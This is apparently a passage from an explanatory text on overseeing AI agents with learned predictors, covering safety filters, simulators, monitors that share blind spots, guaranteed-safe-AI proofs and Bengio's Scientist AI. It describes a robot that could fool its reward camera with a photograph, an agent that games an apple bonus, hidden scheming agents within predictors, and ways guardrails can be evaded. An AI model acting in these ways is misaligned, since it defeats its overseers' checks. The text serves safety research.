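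The present reward function can still receive false information. If the penalty is calculated from the predicted image, the robot might avoid it by holding a photograph of an intact vase in front of its camera. To prevent this, the reward has to depend on a prediction of the vase itself, and the latent state has to distinguish a whole vase from a picture of one. A predictor trained only on the robot's own camera gets little training signal about the difference if the photograph stays in place. A second camera in the corridor, out of the robot's reach, would provide that signal.

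## Using the predictor to oversee the agent

People who supervise an agent can use a predictor to judge hypothetical behaviour before the agent acts, block actions with dangerous predicted outcomes, test a finished policy in simulation, and compare forecasts with events while the agent runs. Each use catches an agent's mistake only if the predictor is accurate in the situation where the agent makes it.

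### Judging imagined behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, introduced ReQueST, which teaches an agent what is unsafe without requiring it to do anything unsafe. Engineers first train a predictor on recorded behaviour. An optimiser then composes an imagined sequence of states and actions, τ, that maximises

J(τ) + λ · log p(τ)

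Here p(τ) is the probability that the predictor gives to the sequence, so a larger λ makes the sequence more realistic. J measures how much a person's judgement of the sequence would teach the reward model, and it takes four forms in turn:

- *Uncertainty* favours sequences on which several reward models disagree.
- *High predicted reward* brings up behaviour that the reward model may overrate.
- *Low predicted reward* brings up dangerous situations, which are rare in ordinary recordings.
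- *Novelty* favours sequences unlike those the person has already judged.

The person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the engineers retrain the reward model on those labels. They repeat this until the person is satisfied, and then a planner uses the reward model to choose actions. For example, a high-reward sequence might show the delivery robot rushing past the table and breaking the vase. The owner could label that step unsafe before the robot broke a real vase.

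Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task. The agent trained in one corner of a square and then started from the opposite corner, next to a trap. ReQueST's reward model correctly identified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that received feedback only on behaviour they had carried out during training never learned about the trap and failed 75% of the time. However, the feedback came from a program with access to the true rewards instead of a person. The random exploration used to train the predictor can also lead to unsafe states.

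In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with real people. An agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena carefully to provide data for the predictor. Judging 700 imagined clips took another 10 hours. Training with ReQueST caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than conventional reinforcement learning, which caused more than 900 even in the best case. All the falls in ReQueST's training were contractors' mistakes, and leaving those recordings out didn't significantly change the finished agent's safety. However, the ReQueST agent collected only two apples on average, while the conventional agent collected all three.

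In another version of the arena, the reward signal depended on the distance between two red blocks. The conventional agent pushed the blocks apart and could barely do the task. Only ReQueST's agent could do it, because people had marked being close to the blocks as bad in the imagined clips. This defence works against the kind of tampering in the robot and terminal example, but only if people recognise tampering when they see it.

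Poor predictions caused many of the remaining failures. Apples appeared and disappeared in the rollouts, which confused both the contractors and the reward model. Rahtz and colleagues had also added a hand-written bonus for eating an apple, which the agent earned whenever the predicted reward was high and then suddenly dropped. The agent sometimes collected this bonus by repeatedly approaching an apple and turning sharply away. The method also works best when danger develops gradually. A robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe almost instantly, so there are few near misses to learn from.

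More recent systems tend to collect people's judgements as labelled images and have a program check each action. With *AnySafe* (2025), a user can set a new constraint while the robot is running by supplying an image of what to avoid. The system treats latent states that are similar enough to the image as failures. The owner of the delivery robot could supply a photograph of shards, although similarity in latent space has the same weaknesses here as it does for goal photographs.

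### Constraints and vetoes

A program can check every action, but someone has to define what it should block. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added a safety constraint to DreamerV3. The agent predicts a cost c as well as a reward r, and its task is to

maximise E[Σ_t γ^t · r_t] subject to E[Σ_t γ^t · c_t] ≤ b

where both averages are over rollouts in the predictor and b is the most cost that people will accept.

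A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty, but not a constraint. With the penalty of 8 for breaking the vase, the robot takes the long corridor. If the owner later doubles the reward for arrival to 20, the short route is worth 14.12 and the long one 13.27, so the robot goes back to the short corridor. Now suppose that breaking the vase has a cost of 1 instead, and that b, the limit on expected cost, is 0.1. The short route has an expected cost of 0.3 × 0.95² = 0.27, which exceeds b, so the constraint rules it out.

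Huang and colleagues enforce the constraint in two main ways. One is a planner based on the cross-entropy method. If enough candidate plans have a predicted cost below the limit, it keeps the ones with the highest reward, and otherwise it keeps the ones with the lowest cost. The other way is to train a policy on

max_π min_{λ≥0} [reward(π) − λ · (cost(π) − b)]

The multiplier λ grows while the cost is above the limit. For the delivery robot, the short corridor stops being worthwhile once λ exceeds 5.58. A fixed penalty has the same threshold, but here training finds it without the owner's help.

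On five simulated navigation tasks, the trained policy earned about as much reward as an earlier agent called LAMBDA, with 94.3% fewer safety violations. The number of violations depended heavily on the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state, which suggests that the constraint works well only if the predictor represents the hazards well.

A *safety filter* is a separate component that can check the actions of any policy, including a human operator. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one inside a world model. A classifier ℓ(z), trained on labelled images, is negative for latent states that show a failure. The filter then learns a safety value:

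V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max_a E[V(z′)] }

An ordinary value function adds up rewards, while this one keeps the worst moment ahead, assuming that the robot does its best to avoid failure from now on. If V is negative, the robot can no longer prevent the failure. At each step the filter predicts the next latent state z′ and applies a simple rule:

- If V(z′) > ε, the robot carries out the policy's action.
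- Otherwise, it carries out the action that leads to the highest V.

In one simulated run, a robot arm knocked two blocks hard enough to topple them. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier detected a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a real robot arm that had to lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. Their 1,300 recordings included 150 demonstrations in which people spilled sweets on purpose. The filter cut the number of spills under a poorly trained policy by 63.6%. The arm still spilled something in 26.4% of trials, but most of those spills were small.

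Because the formula averages over outcomes, the filter can allow an action that risks a bad one. Suppose the short corridor is too narrow to turn around in, and ℓ is 1 for an intact vase and −1 for a broken one. Once the robot has entered, V = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4. This is above zero, so a filter with ε = 0 lets the robot in. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled outcomes instead, which would usually keep the robot out.

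Errors in the predictor are harder to fix because the filter learns from the predictor's rollouts. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car with two areas to avoid, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the predictor generated a rollout of the car driving into that area, it predicted that the car would jump to a safe place in the next frame. A filter trained on such rollouts would let the car drive in. Seo and colleagues therefore train several predictors and also treat strong disagreement between them as a failure, much as MOPO subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) adopts the same measure to stop the safety policy itself from exploiting the model's errors.

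### Testing a policy in a learned simulator

A filter checks one action at a time, but an owner may want to know how a policy behaves overall before releasing it. Rahtz and colleagues hoped to learn this by running their agent inside the learned simulator. Their predictor did not stay coherent for a whole episode or match the arena closely enough, so they instead chose some of the reward model's settings by how the agent performed in the "real" environment. They point out that this wouldn't be an option in a real application.

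Video models have since improved greatly. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team published *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, which uses the company's video generator Veo to test robot policies. The team adapted Veo to take robot actions as input and to keep several camera views consistent. The policy receives an image and chooses actions, Veo generates the images that would follow, and the policy responds to those. Engineers can also edit the first image to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, including hazards they wouldn't want to set up in a real room.

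The team compared the simulator's results with those of more than 1,600 real trials, which tested eight versions of the policy on five tasks for a two-armed robot. Simulated and real performance correlated well enough for the simulator to predict which versions were better, in both familiar and altered scenes. It also predicted which kinds of change would harm performance most, and it exposed unsafe behaviour.

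A high correlation between simulated and real failure rates is good evidence that the simulator ranks policies correctly, but not that it estimates their risk accurately. Suppose three versions of the delivery robot's policy break the vase on 30%, 20% and 10% of real trips, and on 3%, 2% and 1% of simulated ones. The correlation is perfect, but an owner who relies on the simulation and accepts a risk of up to 5% would release all three, even though their real failure rates are all above that limit.

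Detecting rare harms also takes many rollouts. Even in a perfect simulator, a policy with a 0.3% chance of breaking something on each trip would break nothing in 1,000 trips about 5% of the time. A learned simulator can also be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Wang and colleagues warn in their safety survey that realistic images can conceal causal and physical errors. They also note that a physics simulator may come with stated conditions under which it is valid, whereas the validity of a learned one depends on its data and how well it generalises.

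### Comparing forecasts with events

Once the robot is moving, each new observation tests the last prediction. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, use this to correct a weakness of safety filters that rely on disagreement between predictors. They trained a world model on 1,500 recordings of a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The predictors all made the same mistake there, so they agreed, and a filter that relied on their disagreement let the car collide.

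Cao and Bansal instead measure the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one it computes from the new observation:

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖

Recent prediction errors determine a radius q. The filter uses the lowest safety value among all latent states within q of the next predicted state. Suppose the predicted state has a safety value of 0.5, and the value can fall by up to 0.2 for each unit of distance. With a radius of 1, the lowest value is 0.3 and the car continues. With a radius of 3, it is −0.1 and the filter takes over. In the slippery area, the prediction error rose as soon as the car entered, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle in time.

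The method guarantees a limit on how often prediction errors exceed the radius, but not on how often the car crashes. The filter also needs an observable error before the harm occurs, so it corrects too late if the first wrong prediction is that the vase will stay intact.

The videos that world-action models generate make a similar check possible. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small verifier trained to decide whether a robot should keep following its current plan. The verifier receives the latest camera image, the predicted video, the remaining actions and the instruction, and outputs a score between 0 and 1. If the score falls below 0.5, the robot stops and makes a new plan. The world-action model's outputs stay in memory, so a check takes only 0.015 seconds.

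The table gives averages over six tasks on a real two-armed robot.

| When the robot makes a new plan | Success | Time per task |
|---|---|---|
| After every 16 actions | 65.8% | 84 seconds |
| After every 64 actions | 61.7% | 39 seconds |
| When the verifier's score is low, or after 64 actions | 75.0% | 41 seconds |

The predicted video helped the verifier. Removing it lowered the success rate on five difficult simulated tasks from 76.4% to 71.6%. But the verifier missed many failures. In matched simulated runs without verification, the robot failed in 77.8% of the cases where the verifier would have called for a new plan, and in 31.6% of those where it would have let the robot continue.

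A match between forecast and reality means that the plan is on course, but the plan itself may be bad. If the predicted video shows the vase breaking and the vase then breaks, the comparison detects no problem. The verifier learns from failed attempts as well as successful ones, so it can catch some bad plans, but its training labels cover whether the robot can complete the task and leave out side effects such as a broken vase.

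### Two checks with the same blind spot

An overseer that uses the agent's own predictor may be wrong in the same cases as the agent. Suppose the robot's planner misses 10% of dangerous plans, and so does a filter that checks it. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the probability that both miss the same danger is

0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

| Correlation ρ | Dangerous plans that pass both checks, out of 1,000 |
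|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (identical misses) | 100 |

With a correlation of 1, the filter adds nothing. A much weaker filter that misses 30% of dangerous plans, but independently of the other check, would let only 30 through, fewer than the better filter does at a correlation of 0.5. Engineers who measure each check separately would find a 10% miss rate in every row of the table, so they have to test both checks on the same dangerous plans and count the joint misses. In their survey, Wang and colleagues call correlated failures like these *common-mode failure* and associate them with systems in which prediction, evaluation and action share representations and data.

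*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measured the effect in a simulated maze. A planner steered a ball to a goal, and a filter could make the ball brake. Each maze contained a randomly placed block that was visible to the camera. The study compared three filters. The first used the planner's own latent state, the second used the latent state of a copy of the world model that had also trained on safety labels, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. Each filter was set to miss about 2% of all hazards.

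| Filter's latent state | Hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model trained with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

The two filters had similar overall rates but differed greatly on hazards involving the block. To find out why, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was dangerous in one and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The planner's encoder had received images of the block, but its latent state didn't retain information about it. The filter with the separate encoder got both scenes right in 86% of pairs.

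A shared blind spot also makes a filter overcautious. If the filter can't distinguish seven safe situations from three dangerous ones, it has to refuse all ten to block the three. Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells and calculated the *overlap*, the share of safe actions that fall into a cell with at least one dangerous action. They prove that a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to block every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder's.

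Adding safety labels to the world model's training hardly helped, which is evidence against the idea that engineers can fix coverage just by adding another loss. But this result comes from one maze and one world model. The ball also touched a wall more often with the separate encoder's filter, in 6% of episodes compared with 1% or less for the other two filters, perhaps because those stopped the ball so often. The separate encoder used the same camera as the planner, so neither could detect a hazard outside the camera's view.

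### Guarantees relative to a world model

All of these checks reduce risk by an amount that people have to estimate from tests. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose to calculate a limit on the risk instead. Their framework has three components:

- A *world model* M describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
- A *safety specification* φ states which outcomes are acceptable.
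- A *verifier* produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The strongest result of this kind is a quantitative guarantee such as

P_M(φ is violated) ≤ ε

For the delivery robot, φ could be "the vase stays intact". The verifier wouldn't have to understand the policy's goals or reasoning, because the proof covers whatever the policy does. The proof can also use a different world model from the one the agent plans with, so the framework allows an independent check.

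The guarantee is only as good as M. If M's probability for any event differs from the true one by at most d, then

true risk ≤ ε + d

If the verifier proves a limit of 0.1% but M could be wrong by 5 percentage points, the owner knows only that the risk is below 5.1%. A better proof would hardly change that number.

Critics therefore doubt that the approach can work outside controlled settings. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that nobody can model and measure the physical world, including people and their biology, in enough detail to support strong guarantees. An office building, for example, contains visitors, pets and loose cables, and a proof doesn't cover hazards that M leaves out.

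Supporters reply that M doesn't need to be complete or exact, because it can give a range of probabilities where knowledge is lacking. If M puts the risk in the short corridor between 0.1 and 0.5, the verifier has to assume 0.5, and the guarantee holds for any true value in the range. Engineers can also limit the AI system to a narrow task, compare M with observations while the system runs, and switch to a simple backup controller when the two diverge. This approach handles uncertainty about known quantities well, though it means refusing some acceptable plans. It works less well against unknown hazards, because M can give a range for the vase only if it includes the vase, and monitoring helps only when the divergence appears before the harm.

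The British research agency ARIA has funded work on the proposal through its Safeguarded AI programme, but the guarantees that researchers attach to learned world models in 2026 are much more modest. In the maze experiment, for example, the specification is that the ball touches nothing, and the backup is to brake. Instead of a proof, Mootz and colleagues use *conformal calibration*, a statistical method. They took 598 dangerous actions that the filter had not trained on, ranked them by the filter's danger score, and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. If a new dangerous action comes from the same distribution, it has at most an 11/599 (1.8%) chance of scoring below the threshold.

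This limit holds for any classifier, however poor, because a worse one rejects more safe actions. But the 598 examples came from random actions, while a planner searches for actions that score well by its own predictions. Mootz and colleagues leave planned actions for future work. The limit also covers only one dangerous action at a time. If a planner proposed 50 dangerous actions and the filter missed each independently with probability 2%, the chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

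## Predictors that answer questions and never act

Developers could build only the predictor and let people decide what to do with its answers, rather than train a policy and restrain it with filters and monitors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a system, called Scientist AI. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, founded a nonprofit called LawZero to develop it.

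### Theories and answers

Scientist AI has two parts. The first generates theories about the causes and effects that would explain the recorded data. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use the term "world model" only for this part. The second, a neural network called the *inference machine*, uses the theories to answer questions by estimating probabilities, such as the chance that the vase breaks if the delivery robot takes the short corridor.

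The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing Go well takes a large network. If the real world is similar, a modest amount of data could be enough to find good theories. The theories could then generate as much practice material as the inference machine needs.

Several theories usually fit the same data, so the system gives each one a weight. For a theory T and data D,

P(T | D) ∝ 2^{−L(T)} × P(D | T)

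L(T) is the theory's length in bits, so every extra bit halves its starting weight. The weights after accounting for the data form the *Bayesian posterior*. To answer a question, the inference machine approximates the average of all the theories' answers, using these posterior weights. Suppose the robot has never passed the table, and two equally long theories fit everything else equally well. In one, the vase is glued down and can't break, and in the other, it is loose and breaks on 60% of trips. The average forecast is a 0.30 chance of breaking. A network trained in the ordinary way could settle on the first theory and forecast 0.

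### Three ingredients of agency

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues describe agency as a combination of three properties, each a matter of degree: *intelligence* (the ability to learn and reason), *affordances* (the actions open to a system) and *goal-directedness* (a preference for one outcome over another when all else is equal). A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to fit its data is not goal-directed, but one that gives double weight to one category is.

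*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?* argues that an AI system poses a serious risk of escaping human control only if it has intelligence, goals and the ability to act on the world. The system it proposes, Scientist AI, limits the last two. Scientist AI can only output probabilities, and its training gives it no reason to prefer any outcome. It also keeps no memory between questions, because pursuing a goal over time requires storing that goal somewhere.

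Restricting a predictor to answering questions limits its influence less than it seems to, because an answer can move a market or an election if enough people act on it. Most of the safety case therefore depends on the predictor having no goals.

### Separating claims from facts

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a predictor with dangerous hidden goals. A language model learns to continue text as people would, and people often write to persuade or deceive. In the new design, software rewrites each training source as a record of who said what, where and when, such as "the building manager wrote on 3 March that the vase is glued down". That record is true even if the vase is loose. Only direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven statements enter the data as plain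 facts.

Whether the manager's claim is true becomes a hidden variable that the predictor has to estimate, along with other possible causes of the note, such as the manager's motives. Suppose the vase is as likely to be glued as loose. The manager would write the note with probability 0.9 if it were glued, and with probability 0.3 if it were loose, to reassure visitors. Then

P(glued | note) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.75

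and the risk of breakage is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15. A system that imitated the manager would answer that the vase is safe.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) considers an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model would learn to repeat the claims, whereas a predictor trained on the rewritten data would learn from each repetition mainly about the people who make them.

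Nobody has yet specified an algorithm for this rewriting. The predictor also has to give factual answers in fields where almost all of its data are people's claims. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect this to work because a single fact can explain what many people say, but they treat it as an assumption to test. They would train the predictor from scratch, since an existing language model has already learned to imitate people.

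### Forecasts that change the outcome

Even an honest forecast can change the event it describes, for example when a predictor publishes the chance that a bank will fail this year and the bank's depositors react.

| Published forecast | Depositors' reaction | Actual chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | A few withdraw their money | 25% |
| Below 20% | Almost everyone stays | 5% |
| 20% to 70% | Some withdraw | 40% |
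| Above 70% | Most withdraw | 99% |

A forecast that the bank has a 5%, 40% or 99% chance of failing would be correct once published. If the predictor ignored its own influence, it would publish 25%, and the chance of failure would rise to 40%. Critics of Scientist AI point to this loss of accuracy, since people want forecasts in order to act on them. A predictor that allows for its influence avoids the error, but it has to choose among three correct forecasts, and its choice largely determines whether the bank fails.

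Training could bias that choice towards a harmful forecast. Suppose developers define a forecast's loss as the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened after publication. The expected loss is 0.20 for a forecast of 5%, 0.67 for 40% and 0.06 for 99%. Training would favour the 99% forecast, which ruins the bank, because a near-certain failure is the easiest outcome to predict.

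Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore require *consequence invariance*: training must not reward or select a predictor for the effects of its answers. Developers may not even choose between saved versions by comparing their accuracy after release. They may add later events to the data for a new training run, but only as ordinary observations. The training target is the Bayesian posterior for a fixed dataset, and the loss reaches zero only when the predictor matches it. One suitable loss has the form

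loss = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg[Q_past])

Q_past stands for the predictor's explanations of the data D, and Q_future for its forecasts. The stop-gradient keeps errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. The predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of actions, including the consequences of its own answers.

They also define consequence invariance mathematically. Let σ be any relabelling of the future that leaves the past alone and preserves the probabilities the predictor started with. An invariant predictor Q satisfies

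Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

In an example from Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, a marker moves left or right along a line, and any forecast between 1/4 and 3/4 makes itself true. Left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that favours "right" at position 3 must favour "left" equally at position −3. It therefore can't steer the marker to position 5 from both sides, but it could still hold the marker at 0, because reflection leaves that goal unchanged. The amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express, which the researchers leave open. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not every predictor it produces during training, since random initial weights will almost certainly break the symmetry.

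For the bank, the predictor treats publication as an action. A forecast q is consistent if

q = P(failure | do(publish q))

Separate code, called the *scaffold*, chooses among the consistent forecasts by written criteria that people can audit. If the criterion is the least predicted harm, the scaffold publishes the 5% forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a more neutral rule of picking the forecast that commits least about the future. Here that would probably be the 40% forecast, which would make the bank eight times as likely to fail as the 5% forecast would.

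Some questions have no consistent forecast. Suppose the owner moves the vase to safety whenever the forecast risk exceeds 10%. Any forecast above 10% then makes the risk 0, and any forecast of 10% or less leaves it at 30%. The scaffold would publish a forecast just above 10%, because that has the smallest error.

Under the simpler 2025 proposal, users would ask for the probability in an imagined world where nobody receives the answer, and a second copy of the system would check whether revealing it could do harm. This removes the choice between forecasts but brings back the inaccurate 25%. The newer method needs good estimates of what each possible answer would cause, and Fornasiere and colleagues call getting them an open problem. A new predictor has no history of published forecasts to learn from, so Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest setting up toy cases in which forecasts affect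 outcomes and adding the results to its training data.

### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To limit the harm, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues add a guardrail that withholds risky answers. People specify a harmful event H in words, such as the system escaping human oversight. The guardrail then uses the predictor to calculate

increase = logit P(H | do(release the answer)) − logit P(H | do(withhold it))

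where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). If releasing an answer raises the chance of H from 1% to 2%, the increase is 0.70, and a guardrail with a limit of 0.5 withholds the answer. This works only if the predictor understands its own influence. If it assumed that its answers had no effect, every increase would be 0 and the guardrail would release everything.

A predictor counts as dangerous if its use behind the guardrail still raises the log-odds of H by more than a second, overall limit. The central theorem is

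P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If we group predictors with random initial weights into narrow bands by loss, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous share within a band. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound, R times C, would be one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the overall share is too. The theorem is useful only if C and R are both small, and the argument that they are is mostly informal.

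Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect R to be small because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. Their example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users over 100 critical exchanges each. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 exchanges. If 1% of predictors made each error, independently of the others, the share that made all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

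They offer this number only to convey the scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real errors often have a common cause. If one predictor in 1,000 had a flaw that lowered all its estimates of slow psychological harm, R could be about one in 1,000, however many exchanges the harm required. They argue that broad errors raise the loss and so move a predictor into a different band. But R is the worst case over all bands, and a flaw confined to one kind of harm may add little to the loss, just as a small vase adds little to a reconstruction loss. They therefore require safety questions to make up a minimum share of the training, which helps with harms that the designers have thought of.

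C should be small because training contains no signal that directly favours dangerous predictors. Their share could increase only if dangerousness happened to correlate with something training does favour, such as accuracy. The theorem assumes a limit on this increase.

Even if both factors are small, the theorem has a narrow scope:

- It excludes honest, uncoordinated mistakes. A single forecast that is too low can break the vase.
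- It measures danger by the Bayesian posterior, not by the real world. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, an ideal predictor will miss it too.
- It assumes that an ideal predictor behind the guardrail would be safe over its whole period of use.
- It doesn't cover people who misuse accurate answers, attacks through malicious questions, or several predictors that interact.
- It doesn't cover agents built on the predictor.

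Bengio, Richardson and colleagues also give a weaker result that doesn't need C or R. As computing power grows, the predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, and its safety approaches that of the ideal predictor. The result doesn't guarantee the safety of a predictor that stops short of this limit, as every real one will.

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It proposes training predictors from many random starting points and searching narrow loss bands for dangerous ones. This search could refute the claim that R is small by finding many, but it could not confirm the claim. Other proposed tests would check whether the predictor gives the same answer to paraphrased questions and keeps "X is true" apart from "someone claimed X". Some evidence suggests that the basic method can work. According to Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, researchers have trained networks to generate causal theories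 roughly in proportion to their posterior weights. Those theories were short and covered specialised domains, and nobody had tried such methods at the scale of leading AI systems when the proposal appeared.

### Agents inside the predictor

A predictor has to model people to forecast what they will do, and a detailed model of an agent might start to act like one. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that a system trained on human data could learn to play a malicious character, as a language model can. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer that the predictor's posterior can include a theory about a malicious agent without the predictor adopting that agent's aims. If the evidence suggested that a hidden agent was scheming, the forecast risk of harm would rise and the guardrail would withhold more answers.

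The preference for short theories also counts against hidden agents. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues calculate that 10 extra bits of "agentic instructions" would divide a theory's starting weight by 1,024. The real penalty could be smaller, because a theory that explains human writing already has to describe many agents with aims. It could reuse one of those descriptions for a hidden agent, adding only the few bits needed to connect it to the output.

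A more difficult case is a goal that forms in the network's weights and does not appear in any theory. Search helps predict games and proofs, so a network trained only to predict could learn to search internally, and that search could come to serve a goal of its own. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues rely partly on a component called the Explainer, which writes statements that might explain an event. The predictor estimates whether each statement is true and uses the statements to improve its answer. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues argue that a hidden agent would either show up in these explanations or have to distort many safety forecasts in a coordinated way, which returns to the argument about R.

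They acknowledge that a network could hold beliefs it never states. Researchers call the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows *eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio accepts that the system may withhold knowledge but argues that it won't lie. This is good enough for a guardrail only if missing knowledge leads the system to report uncertainty, which makes the guardrail stricter, rather than a low estimate of risk.

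*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* also objects that a system can't learn what causes what without acting. A commenter replied that causes usually come before their effects and that people's causal language is usually right. The critic answered that a system relying on this language would only index existing knowledge.

The objection is right about purely observational data, as the drivers' recordings showed. But people can run the experiments for the predictor. Its data can include past experiments, and Bengio, Cohen and colleagues want it to suggest informative new ones. Until those are run, its probabilities can reflect the uncertainty. In Yu's example of the hidden coin, setting the action to 1 produces an outcome of 1 either every time or half the time, depending on the environment. A Bayesian predictor that assigned both environments equal probability would give that outcome a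 probability of 0.75, while a model that copied the pattern in the recordings would give it a probability of 1.

### Building an agent on the predictor

Users can turn a predictor into an agent with a short program that adds a planner. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 of a similar program that repeatedly queries a predictor about what an agent would do to achieve a goal and then takes that action.

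Fornasiere and colleagues propose letting public users ask only factual questions, and none about the behaviour of agents. This would block the program that asks what an agent would do, but not a planner, which needs to ask only about consequences. Another copy of the predictor would reject questions whose answers are likely to cause serious harm, but it might fail to detect a harmful plan that a user had split into many innocent-looking questions.

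Even a single answer could lead someone to build an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* describes someone asking how to cure cancer and getting a plan to build an agent that would do it. In LawZero's design, a separate generator proposes such ideas and the neutral predictor only judges them. The guardrail can withhold the plan if it forecasts harm, but anyone who does receive the plan still has to decide whether to follow it.

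LawZero also wants to build agents. *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with 80,000 Hours, describes a plan to use Scientist AI first as an independent guardrail and later as the basis for agents. According to the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, Bengio believes that the predictor can become a capable agent without losing its "safety guarantees". Critics doubt that the approach would be as solid in practice and worry that it will arrive too late to matter because leading AI systems are advancing so fast. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms that LawZero is researching agents and that the published argument doesn't cover their safety.

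If developers freeze the predictor and never train it on the agent's successes and failures, attaching a planner gives the predictor's weights no new goals. The result about hidden goals in the predictor would then still apply, under the same assumptions, but the agent as a whole would need a further argument.

As with the safety filters, a planner that searches through many plans can make the predictor's rare mistakes likely. These can all be honest mistakes, and the theorem excludes honest mistakes.

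Small risks can also add up over a long task. Suppose the guardrail allows any action that raises the log-odds of harm by less than 0.1, and the agent takes 50 actions that each raise them by 0.09. If these increases accumulate, the odds of harm grow by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90, and a risk of 0.1% becomes 8.3%. To address this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues suggest giving the system a total risk budget to divide among its actions, but they leave the details to future work.

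Withholding an answer is usually harmless, but stopping an agent may not be. If a guardrail makes a self-driving car brake on a motorway, the braking can cause the accident the guardrail was meant to prevent. The agent would therefore need a safe fallback for every situation it could enter.

Finally, an agent's work could affect how developers train the next predictor. The agent decides where to go and what to record, so its goal influences the new data, much as Dreamer's actor influences the data its predictor learns from. Developers will also want to keep whichever predictor makes the agent most successful. That would select predictors for the consequences of their answers, which violates consequence invariance. For the argument to hold, developers would have to choose predictors by their performance on fixed data, even when a different version made a better agent.
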